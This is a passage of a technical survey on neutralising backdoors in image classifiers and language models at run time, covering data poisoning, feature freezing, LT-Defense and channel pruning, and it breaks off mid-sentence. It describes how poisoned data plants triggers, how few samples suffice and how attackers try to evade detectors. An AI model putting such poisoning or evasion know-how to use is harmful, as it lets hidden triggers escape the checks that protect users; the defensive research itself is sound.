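# Neutralising backdoors at test time by freezing features inside a deployed model

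## Backdoors, internal features and ways to freeze them

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. It maps inputs that contain a trigger, called triggered inputs, to an output an attacker chose, while the model handles other inputs, called clean inputs, normally. The trigger may be a sticker on an object, a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a style of writing. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoors to 2017.

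One early attack on face recognition used a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced it in *Fine-Pruning* by pasting the glasses onto training photographs of 180 people and relabelling those photographs as a single target person. The trained network recognised 97.8% of ordinary faces correctly, but it identified the person as the target in every test photograph with the glasses.

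One family of defences leaves the trained weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs. The defender looks for the features that carry the trigger's effect and freezes them, which means overriding their values before they affect the output. A feature can be any internal quantity, from the output of a single neuron to a direction in a long vector.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

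An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the chosen output. The training procedure itself can stay exactly as it was. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the developer ends up with a benign set $D^b$ and a poisoned set $D^p$, and training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise one sum over both:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D^b} L(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D^p} L(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y)$$

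Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from the label. A network with spare capacity can make both terms small by learning the real task and an exception for the trigger.

The clean examples help the attacker, because they show that the trigger, and nothing else in the poisoned examples, goes with the wrong label. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network classified patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. The network almost never classified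 unpatched test digits as 7. In the first training set, the shape of a 0 or a 3 predicts the label 7 as well as the patch does. The added images have the same shapes but no patch and different labels, so the patch becomes the better predictor.

An attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to install a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a language model with 4 billion parameters, and counts a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, success became common from about 1,000, and the poisoned share of the data showed no steady relation to the outcome. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning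 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

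The attacker can choose which examples receive the trigger and what happens to their labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of another class and relabels them to the target, as with the sunglasses. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct label. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, write the two poisoned sets as follows, with $\tau(x)$ for the input $x$ after insertion of the trigger, $y_s$ for the source label and $y_t$ for the target label:

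$$D_{\text{dirty}}=\{(\tau(x),\,y_t) : y=y_s\}\qquad D_{\text{clean}}=\{(\tau(x),\,y) : y=y_t\}$$

Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can contribute data but can't control how the developer labels it. It also passes a human check more easily, because each label matches its example. However, the network learns a weaker link between the trigger and the label, because a photograph of a dog labelled "dog" already gives it plenty of evidence for that label without the trigger. Attackers therefore often design the trigger to distort the network's internal representation of the image, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes.

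Clean-label attacks on images may need a great deal of poisoned data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two of them, SIG and CL, succeeded on only 48.18% and 1.78% of triggered inputs when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the target class. Its main tests poisoned 50% of the class. The size of the class also limits how much data the attacker can poison. In CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, an attacker who poisons every image of one class has poisoned only 1% of the data.

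### Why repair a model without retraining it

Retraining from scratch on trustworthy data would remove the problem, but many deployers cannot do it. Liu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources training because it takes too much computation, receives the finished weights, and can check little beyond accuracy on some held-out examples. Users who download a model from a public repository are in a worse position because they usually cannot access the training data. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume access to clean training data in that setting. They think a defender is more likely to have fresh data of the same kind.

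Further training on clean data costs less, but its effect on a backdoor is hard to predict. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the clean later stages that turn a raw language model into a working agent, and that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning. A deployer who does not know the trigger cannot directly check which of these outcomes has occurred.

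Another option is to screen inputs and refuse the suspicious ones, which works for some services but not others. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has to classify a traffic sign with an attacker's sticker on it. The vehicle cannot skip the sign, so it needs the correct reading immediately. Working inside the network has the advantage of speed. In the paper's tests, a method that cleans each image with a separate generative model took about 1.4 to 1.6 seconds per image, while the paper's own method, which corrects the classifier's internal state, took roughly 11 to 27 milliseconds.

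### Measuring the attack and the repair

Three measurements matter. Write $F$ for the model under test, with whatever defence is running:

- Attack success rate (ASR): the share of triggered inputs for which $F(\tau(x))=y_t$, the attacker's target.
- Clean accuracy: the share of clean inputs for which $F(x)=y$, the true label.
- Recovery accuracy: the share of triggered inputs for which $F(\tau(x))=y$, the true label.

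Guo and colleagues compute the ASR only on inputs from outside the target class. If they included that class, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test with ten equally large classes, just by classifying the target-class inputs correctly. The third measure has several names. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) uses "recovery accuracy", Ahlers and colleagues use "poisoned accuracy", and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "robust accuracy" in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences.

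A low ASR shows only that the model rarely gives the attacker's answer. If a defence scrambled every triggered image so badly that a classifier with 100 classes guessed at random, the ASR would fall to about 1%, but the recovery accuracy would also be about 1%. On inputs from outside the target class, the two figures add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of answers that are neither the attacker's nor correct. Wu and colleagues found that this share grew with the number of classes and was smallest on a dataset with 10 classes and largest on one with 200. With only two classes it is zero, because any answer other than the target must be correct. Results on two-class tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, are therefore weak evidence about recovery in general.

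For models that write text, the meaning of ASR and clean accuracy depends on the task. Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They define ASR as the share of triggered texts that switch, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered texts that do not. A model could therefore score 100% on clean accuracy even if it had become worse at answering questions. According to Abad and colleagues, only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report clean accuracy at all.

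### Places to intervene

In many image classifiers, the smallest candidate for freezing is a ReLU unit, an artificial neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is dormant when its output is zero. Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every location of an image, and the grid of values that one filter produces is a channel. Freezing a channel overrides every value in the grid at once.

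Language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An attention head brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at its own position. One layer changes the stream $r$ by simple addition:

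$$r_{\text{out}} = r_{\text{in}} + \sum_h a_h + m$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m$ that of the MLP. A defender can override a single $a_h$, override $m$, or edit the stream $r$ itself.

A single coordinate of $r$ usually mixes several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor handle on a trigger. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites $r$ as a list of features, only a few of them active at a time. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, encoding and decoding are

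$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r-b_{\text{pre}})\big)\qquad \hat r=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $r$; one dictionary in the paper has 131,000 features. The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ come from training the SAE to make $\hat r$ close to $r$. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_{\text{dec}}[i]$ in the residual stream, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present.

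The reconstruction is never exact, so replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ would damage the model even before any repair. The remedy is to put the reconstruction error back after changing $z$ to $z'$:

$$r' = \text{Dec}(z') + \big(r-\text{Dec}(z)\big) = r+\sum_i (z'_i-z_i)\,W_{\text{dec}}[i]$$

The second form follows because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, which cancels. Freezing an SAE feature therefore moves the residual stream along that feature's direction by exactly the amount needed to reach the new value. Steering also adds or subtracts this direction, but the user picks the amount.

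### Four ways to freeze a feature

Let $f_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$ on input $x$. The four operations differ in what they write in its place.

| Operation | New value of the feature | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | None needed |
| Mean ablation | $\mu_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(x_n)$ | Clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ |
| Capping | $\min(f_i(x),\,c_i)$ | A limit $c_i$, usually set from clean inputs |
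| Clamping | $f_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ | A reference, such as a clean model's value on the same input |

Zeroing and mean ablation set a feature to the same value for every input, so any information the feature carried is lost. Capping changes the feature only when its value exceeds a limit. Clamping sets the feature to a reference value, so the result can still vary with the input if the reference does.

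Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU unit or an SAE feature because it is the value the feature takes when it is off. The output of an attention head or an MLP has no such off value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for these components, and later layers may never have received it in training. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts that one task needs, preserving performance required keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. Computing the mean also involves choices. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes it over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.

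The choice of replacement value can change what an experiment appears to show. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and overwrote all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros, and in 3% when they came from a different input. Much of what a language model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts, and writing zeros removed that opposition too. A defence that works with one replacement value may therefore fail with another, even when the defender has found the right component.

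Freezing a feature overrides a value that the model's weights would otherwise produce, and leaves the weights unchanged. In training, by contrast, engineers freeze a layer by stopping the optimiser from updating its weights, and the layer still responds to every new input. Zeroing a channel for every input has the same effect as deleting it, which is how Liu and colleagues pruned backdoored image classifiers, but an override at run time is easier to undo.

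### A worked example with two classes

Take a classifier that chooses between classes A and B by comparing two scores:

$$\text{score A}=2a\qquad\text{score B}=b+3t$$

The features $a$, $b$ and $t$ are never negative. An ordinary image of class A has $a=2$, $b=0.4$ and $t=0$, so score A is 4, score B is 0.4, and the model classifies the image as A. The attacker's trigger raises $t$ to 2, which increases score B to 6.4, so the model classifies the image as B.

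The defender has correctly found that $t$ carries the trigger, but $t$ also helps the model classify clean images. An ordinary image of class B has $a=1$, $b=0.4$ and $t=1$, and the model classifies it correctly, by 3.4 to 2, only because of $t$. If clean images of the two kinds are equally common, the clean mean of $t$ is 0.5.

| Treatment of $t$ | Image A with trigger (A : B) | Clean image B (A : B) |
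|---|---|---|
| None | 4 : 6.4, wrong | 2 : 3.4, right |
| Zeroing | 4 : 0.4, right | 2 : 0.4, wrong |
| Mean ablation at 0.5 | 4 : 1.9, right | 2 : 1.9, wrong |
| Capping at 1 | 4 : 3.4, right | 2 : 3.4, right |

Zeroing $t$ brings the ASR to zero and recovers the correct label for the triggered image, but it misclassifies every clean image like B. Mean ablation also misclassifies B, though narrowly. Capping $t$ at 1, its highest value on clean images, classifies both images correctly. Clamping would too, if a clean model supplied $t=0$ for the triggered image and $t=1$ for image B.

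The cap also has a weakness, because it still lets the trigger add 3 points to score B. A fainter image of class A, with $a=1.5$, would score 3 for A and 3.4 for B, so the model would misclassify it as B, whereas zeroing would have prevented the error.

Now suppose that $t$ never fires on clean images, and that the network recognises class B from $b$ alone. Zeroing $t$ then changes no clean image's scores, because $t$ is already zero on all of them. The mean and maximum of $t$ on clean images are also zero, so mean ablation and capping are identical to zeroing. The choice between the operations matters only when the trigger shares a feature with normal behaviour.

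### What a defender may have to work with

All four operations require access to the model's internal state, so a customer who can only send inputs to a remote service and read the answers cannot use them. They do not require the training data, so someone who holds only the weights can use them. Abad and colleagues class this intermediate level of access as grey-box.

Clean samples are the most common additional resource. A few are enough to compute a feature's normal mean or set a cap on it, and to measure how much the repair harms normal performance. However, the defender cannot tell from these samples which feature the trigger uses. A clean model helps the defender both find that feature, by comparing the two models feature by feature, and clamp it to its value in the clean model. For a fine-tuned language model, the public base model may serve as the clean model if it is free of the backdoor,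 as in one version of Zeng and colleagues' clamping method.

Triggered samples point to the feature more directly, but a defender has them only if an attack has already taken place and something has flagged the inputs. Knowing the trigger is better still, because the defender can add it to any clean input and compare the two versions. Ahlers and colleagues tested both situations with a method that subtracts the trigger's average effect from a network's internal vector. They used a classifier with 91% clean accuracy and a trigger that subtly warps the whole image. Recovery accuracy reached 89.7% with 100 matched pairs. With 100 clean images and a stream of unmatched triggered ones, it was 71.4% by the tenth triggered image. Part of that difference may come from the choice of layer, since the first test used the layer that gave the best result and the second used one chosen by an automatic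 rule.

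## LT-Defense: screening a language model's output features

In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Xu, Fang and colleagues presented *LT-Defense*, a method for finding and containing backdoors in language models. Its last step, which they called "test-time backdoor freezing", compares the model's whole output vector for an input with its output vectors for some clean texts, and flags the input if the difference is too large. Despite the name, this step does not zero, average, cap or clamp any feature.

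*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) distinguishes defences that detect triggered inputs and abstain on them from those that detect backdoored models. LT-Defense does both. Its first steps use clean texts to judge whether a model has a backdoor, and its last step screens each incoming text.

### Backdoors in the output vector

A pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa turns a text into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base version of the model and 1,024 in the large version. To sort news articles by topic, a developer can add a small classifier that takes this vector as input. In prompt-tuning, the developer trains the classifier and a small set of extra parameters but leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. The same pretrained model can then be used for many tasks, so a backdoor in it can affect all of them.

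Three attacks, POR, BToP and NeuBA, exploit this arrangement. The attacker does not know what the model will later classify, so they cannot target a particular label. Instead, they tie each trigger to a fixed output vector, and the developer's classifier then gives every text with that trigger whatever label it assigns to the vector. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSanitator* that attackers usually plant several triggers whose vectors point in different directions, so that at least one gets a useful label. They also found that these backdoors gradually faded when developers fine-tuned all the weights on more data, but persisted under prompt-tuning.

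Xu and colleagues call such attacks task-agnostic. Their paper also covers task-related attacks, in which the attacker chooses what the model will produce, such as a particular token, a refusal or a web address.

### The long-tail effect

A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes, the head classes, hold most of the examples and the other classes hold few. A model trained on such data tends to predict the head classes even for inputs from other classes. Poisoning can create the same imbalance. Suppose a news dataset has 1,000 articles on each of four topics, and an attacker adds 300 triggered articles labelled "sport". Sport now accounts for about 30% of the data instead of 25%, so a model trained on it may be more likely to label an ambiguous article as sport.

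Xu and colleagues argue that a backdoor's target becomes a head class in this way, which shifts the model's outputs on clean texts towards it. The shift need not change any answers, and the twelve backdoored news classifiers in their main test still labelled 91% to 94% of clean articles correctly. But the scores behind those answers may contain a trace of the attack, which a defender can look for using only clean texts.

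Most earlier methods searched for a trigger, or for an output that some trigger could force. This is manageable for a classifier with two labels, but a model that predicts the next token may have a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, and searching separately for each possible target would take too much computation.

### Scoring the model on clean texts

The first step counts how often each output feature is positive. For $N$ clean texts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, let

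$$p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_n)>0\big]$$

LT-Defense classifies feature $i$ as a head feature if $p_i$ is below 0.02 or above 0.98, which means its sign hardly depends on the text's content. Xu and colleagues used 500 texts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so a head feature is positive on fewer than 10 of them or on more than 490.

Every model has some head features, so the second step looks at their share of all $K$ output features. This is the Head-Feature Rate (HFR):

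$$\text{HFR}=\frac{\text{number of head features}}{K}$$

The method treats a model as backdoored if its HFR falls outside a normal range for its architecture. Xu and colleagues set each range from five benign models. For RoBERTa-large, the range was 0.3 to 0.5. One benign model had an HFR of 0.429 (about 439 of its 1,024 features), while a model with a BToP backdoor had 0.807 (about 826).

But a backdoor does not always raise the HFR. Xu and colleagues also checked eleven public models from Hugging Face, three of them backdoored, and classified all eleven correctly. A backdoored BERT scored 0.075 and a backdoored RoBERTa-base scored 0.276, both below the normal range. Another backdoored BERT scored 0.419, above the upper limit of 0.4. Two of these three scores were within 0.025 of the edge of the range. Under the simplest version of the long-tail argument, a backdoored model should have more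 head features, but only one of the three did. The score may work because these attacks disturb the output vector in some way, whether or not the disturbance looks like a long tail.

For models that generate text, LT-Defense uses a different score. The defender averages the model's scores for every token over about 50 clean prompts and ranks the tokens from highest to lowest. If $r(t)$ is the rank of token $t$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, the Abnormal Token Score (ATS) is

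$$\text{ATS}(t)=\frac{\left|r_{\text{benign}}(t)-r_{\text{test}}(t)\right|}{|V|}$$

The defender computes the ATS for the suspect model's top-ranked tokens. In one example, an attacker trained a model to insert a web address into its answers. The token "http" ranked 9,600th in a benign reference model and second in the poisoned one, which gives an ATS of $(9600-2)/50265\approx 0.19$. Xu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the task. Letting the model continue from an abnormal token can also reveal the attacker's target. For two models trained to refuse requests, this recovered the planted refusal sentences word for word.

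### Detection results

The main detection test covered 1,440 models. Xu and colleagues built 30 benign and 30 backdoored models for each combination of eight architectures and three task-agnostic attacks. LT-Defense made 27 errors (13 false alarms and 14 misses), an accuracy of about 98%. More than half of the errors were on RoBERTa-large, where the method missed 6 of the 30 models with a NeuBA backdoor.

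On the six architectures where both methods were tested, LT-Defense averaged 97.7% accuracy and LMSanitator, a method by Wei and colleagues, averaged 94.0%. LT-Defense was also much faster, taking one to four seconds per model compared with three to ten minutes for LMSanitator.

LT-Defense made no errors on models trained with BToP to produce a chosen token, or on models trained with the AutoPoison attack to refuse requests or insert phrases. The AutoPoison result is less impressive because that attack has no trigger and changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so a score computed on ordinary prompts measures its effect directly.

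LT-Defense performed less well on PoisonPrompt, which attacks models adapted to classification by prompt-tuning. LT-Defense detected every backdoored model but wrongly flagged 21 of 180 benign ones, or about 12%. In these tasks the model answers with one of a few label words, such as "worst" or "delightful" for film reviews. Training on the task makes those words and their synonyms far more likely than other tokens, which creates a long tail even without an attack. Xu and colleagues suggest filtering out the task's own tokens, which should reduce false alarms but could also hide a backdoor that targets a label word.

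### The rule called freezing

Suppose the defender has found a backdoor and wants to use the model anyway. LT-Defense then keeps a set of reference vectors $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the model's output vectors for $n$ clean texts. When a new text arrives and produces the vector $v$, the rule flags it if

$$\cos(f_i,v)<\cos(f_i,f_j)\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The rule therefore flags a text only if its vector is less similar to each reference than all the other references are.

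In a two-dimensional example of the rule, three reference vectors lie at 0, 10 and 20 degrees. A larger angle means a lower cosine similarity, and the largest angle between any two references is 20 degrees.

| New vector | Angles to the references at 0°, 10° and 20° | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean text at 25° | 25°, 15°, 5° | Passes |
| Unusual clean text at 45° | 45°, 35°, 25° | Flagged, a false alarm |
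| Triggered text at 90° | 90°, 80°, 70° | Flagged |

With these references, the rule passes every vector from −20 to 40 degrees and flags everything else. Adding a single unusual reference text can let the trigger through. If the defender adds the 45-degree text to fix the false alarm, the triggered vector at 90 degrees is 45 degrees from the new reference, exactly as far as the reference at 0 degrees is. The triggered vector is then no longer less similar to the new reference than every other reference is, so the rule passes it.

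The defender has no threshold to adjust and can change how strict the rule is only by choosing different references. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method with an adjustable cut-off. It measures how far an input lies from clean data in every layer of the model, and rejects inputs beyond a cut-off set so that about 5% of clean validation texts in the protected class fail. On film reviews, averaged over six attacks, the method wrongly rejected 6.0% of the clean test texts that the model had put in that class, and missed 0.5% of the triggered ones. Xu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the cosine rule, although false alarms probably account for its loss of accuracy on clean texts.

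LT-Defense also does not specify, in the main text or the appendix, what the system returns for a flagged text. The system could refuse to answer or send the text to a person, but the rule does not produce a corrected label, so the published results include no recovery accuracy.

### The test on AG News

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics. They made twelve backdoored models by planting POR, BToP and NeuBA backdoors in the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BERT, then prompt-tuned each one to classify news. They used 200 randomly chosen AG News texts as references.

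The attacks mostly follow the set-up of Wei and colleagues, who count the ASR strictly. Each model has several triggers, and the attack succeeds on a text if any of them causes a wrong label, so a defence gets credit for a text only if it stops all of them.

The cosine rule reduced the ASR from between 95.4% and 100% without a defence to between 0% and 1.6%. Clean accuracy fell most on BERT-large with a POR backdoor, from 91.68% to 90.02%. The check took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds per text, since it only compares vectors that the model has already computed.

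The researchers compared the rule with two other defences. ONION looks for words that do not fit the sentence. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the wording is. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes the procedure, ONION removes each word in turn and records how much the perplexity falls:

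$$s_i=p_0-p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. A high score suggests that the word is a trigger, so ONION deletes words whose score exceeds a threshold.

Before deployment, LMSanitator looks for the attacker's output vectors by searching the pretrained model for inputs that push many different texts to the same unusual output. It stores the outputs it finds. During use, it checks whether the signs of a text's output features match those of a stored vector in at least about 80% of positions. If they do, it deletes words from the text, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears. The model then classifies the remaining text.

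The table gives averages over the twelve classifiers, calculated from the published results, with the range or the worst case in brackets.

| Defence | ASR with the defence | Loss of clean accuracy, in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 39.1% (36.0–44.9%) | 1.9 (worst 3.9) | About 1.6 seconds per text |
| LMSanitator | 3.0% (0.0–13.2%) | 0.3 (worst 0.6) | 1.8 to 9.2 hours of searching per model |
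| Cosine rule of LT-Defense | 0.6% (0.0–1.6%) | 0.6 (worst 1.7) | 0.2–0.3 milliseconds per text |

ONION did worst on both accuracy and ASR. Xu and colleagues set its threshold to zero, following the official code, so it deleted every word whose removal made the text more fluent, and many such words are harmless. ONION is also slow because it runs GPT-2 again for each word it removes. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports a similar average of 1.52 seconds and notes that longer texts take more time.

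More recent results for ONION support the same conclusion. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran ONION on BERT models they had fully fine-tuned on AG News. It reduced the ASR of two versions of POR from 78.0% to 29.7% and from 91.4% to 38.5%. These figures include some ordinary classification errors, since even a model without a backdoor had an ASR of 5.6%.

The gap between the cosine rule and LMSanitator is smaller than it looks from the ASR column. LMSanitator reduced clean accuracy less on average, and it tries to give every triggered text its correct label, whereas the cosine rule only has to flag the text. For an operator who can discard suspicious inputs, the cosine rule is much quicker to set up and was slightly more reliable in this test. An operator who must answer every input gets more from LMSanitator, despite the hours of searching it requires.

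### Beyond the tested attacks

No later study appears to have tested or adopted the cosine rule, but other work has examined its assumptions. Zhao and colleagues compared the output vectors of a clean BERT with those of a BERT carrying an output-vector backdoor. Adding a trigger to a text barely changed its vector in the clean model (average cosine similarity 0.97) but made it nearly perpendicular to the original in the backdoored model (0.08). The average similarity between different clean texts was slightly higher in the backdoored model, at 0.69 compared with 0.64, which is the direction the long-tail argument predicts.

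These measurements help explain why the rule did so well on AG News. POR, BToP and NeuBA all work by moving the output vector, which is what the rule checks. The averages do not guarantee success, though, because the rule depends on the least similar pairs of references, and a varied set of clean texts may include some very dissimilar pairs.

An attacker who targets a particular label can move the output vector less far, because it only has to cross the boundary between two classes. The vector may end up among those of ordinary texts from the target class. Chen and colleagues tested six attacks of this kind on a BERT model that classified film reviews. For each of the model's 12 layers, they measured how well distance from clean data separated triggered texts from clean ones. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random triggered text lies farther from the clean data than a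 random clean text does. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

For every attack, at least one layer had an AUROC close to 100%, but often it was not the last layer. Against the RIPPLES attack, the AUROC was 99.2% in the sixth layer and 51.8% in the twelfth. Chen and colleagues used a different distance measure from the cosine rule, so the figures do not transfer exactly. They still suggest that a defence that reads only the final output could miss some backdoors almost entirely, even when the trigger is easy to detect a few layers earlier.

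Later evidence on internal representations is similarly mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that use a language model's internal representations all exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. In the same paper, a method that does not depend on activation patterns perfectly detected triggered inputs to a model designed to evade such detectors.

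How a developer adapts the model may also matter. Zhao and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning changes the output vectors so much that defences computed beforehand stop working. This objection applies most directly to LMSanitator, which stores the attacker's vectors in advance. A defender using the cosine rule can compute new reference vectors after fine-tuning. But Xu and colleagues tested the rule only with prompt-tuning, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so it is unknown whether triggered texts would still stand out from the new reference vectors.

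Xu and colleagues considered attackers who know about LT-Defense. They tried two ways of evading the Head-Feature Rate and one of evading the Abnormal Token Score. Each could lower the score, but the ASR also fell sharply. None of the three attacks targeted the cosine rule. The closest test comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tried to keep the output vectors of triggered texts close to those of clean texts while planting NeuBA and POR backdoors. These attacks had low success rates on all four tasks they tested. Evading the rule therefore seems difficult for backdoors that depend on an unusual output vector, but that result is little evidence about backdoors like RIPPLES, which target a label directly.

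## Switching off channels in image classifiers

The cosine rule can only flag a suspicious input. To correct the model's answer, a defender has to change something inside the network. In an image classifier, this usually means switching off channels. Researchers call this pruning and often call the channels neurons. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, note that most pruning defences multiply each channel's output by a mask while the network runs, rather than editing the weights directly. A mask value of 0 zeroes the channel for every input. Deciding which channels to zero is the hard part.

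### Removing channels that clean images do not use

Fine-Pruning (Liu et al., 2018) is based on the observation that triggered inputs activate some channels that are almost dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network and records each channel's average activation in the last convolutional layer. They remove channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was about 4 points in the paper. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect.

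Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first channels removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning removes channels the model needs to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy starts to fall.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three attacks. The first was the sunglasses attack on face recognition. The second added a noise pattern to a recording of a spoken digit, which made the network report the next digit up. The third put a sticky note on a traffic sign, which made the network misread the sign. This last attack had no particular target, so its attack success rate measures how much the trigger reduced accuracy.

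| Task | ASR without a defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The attack success rate dropped sharply only after the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. A defender without triggered inputs cannot see this drop, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls and hope that they have removed the trigger's channels by then.

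### When the trigger shares channels with normal behaviour

Liu and colleagues then built backdoors that used the same channels as clean inputs, and pruning alone failed. On faces, the ASR did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. On spoken digits, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55 points instead of 4. On traffic signs, the ASR stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

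Their solution was to fine-tune the pruned network on clean data, which reduced the attack success rate of these backdoors to 0% on faces and digits and 37% on traffic signs. Pruning removes dormant channels, whose weights fine-tuning barely changes because these channels don't affect the output on clean data. If the trigger shares its channels with clean inputs, pruning misses them, but fine-tuning changes their weights. A deployer who wants to leave the weights alone can use only the pruning step.

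A backdoor can also share channels with normal classification when the attacker is not trying to evade pruning. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed one filter at a time, along with its channel, from backdoored classifiers and measured the loss on clean and triggered images. Removing some filters, which they call hybrid filters, increased both losses, so those filters contributed to both normal classification and the backdoor.

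In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), pruning failed against a clean-label attack. The paper's explanation is that such an attack has to use neurons that already process clean examples. Its tests used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The ASR did not change in three settings. The largest drop in the others was 28 points, with a standard error of 27 points, so it may have been chance. Clean labels do not always make pruning harder, however. When Li and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on ordinary image classifiers, it left ASRs of 24% and 36% for two clean-label attacks, but 76% for a dirty-label attack that blends a faint pattern into the image.

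### Finding triggered images in live traffic

An attacker has to send triggered images to exploit a backdoor, and those images can help the defender find it. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, CVPR 2024) uses them to repair a model already in service. Its method, Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD), needs a batch of about 100 unlabelled images from live traffic, some of them triggered, and no separate set of clean images. In the main tests, ten of the 100 images contained the trigger.

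The first stage tries to pick out the triggered images. The researchers' own detector, Detection During Pruning (DDP), tests each image as follows:

1. Find channels that the image activates strongly but that matter little to the model's predictions on the batch as a whole.
2. Zero these channels, stopping early if accuracy on the batch falls too far.
3. Run the whole batch through the pruned network and count how many predictions change.

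The result is the image's prediction change score:

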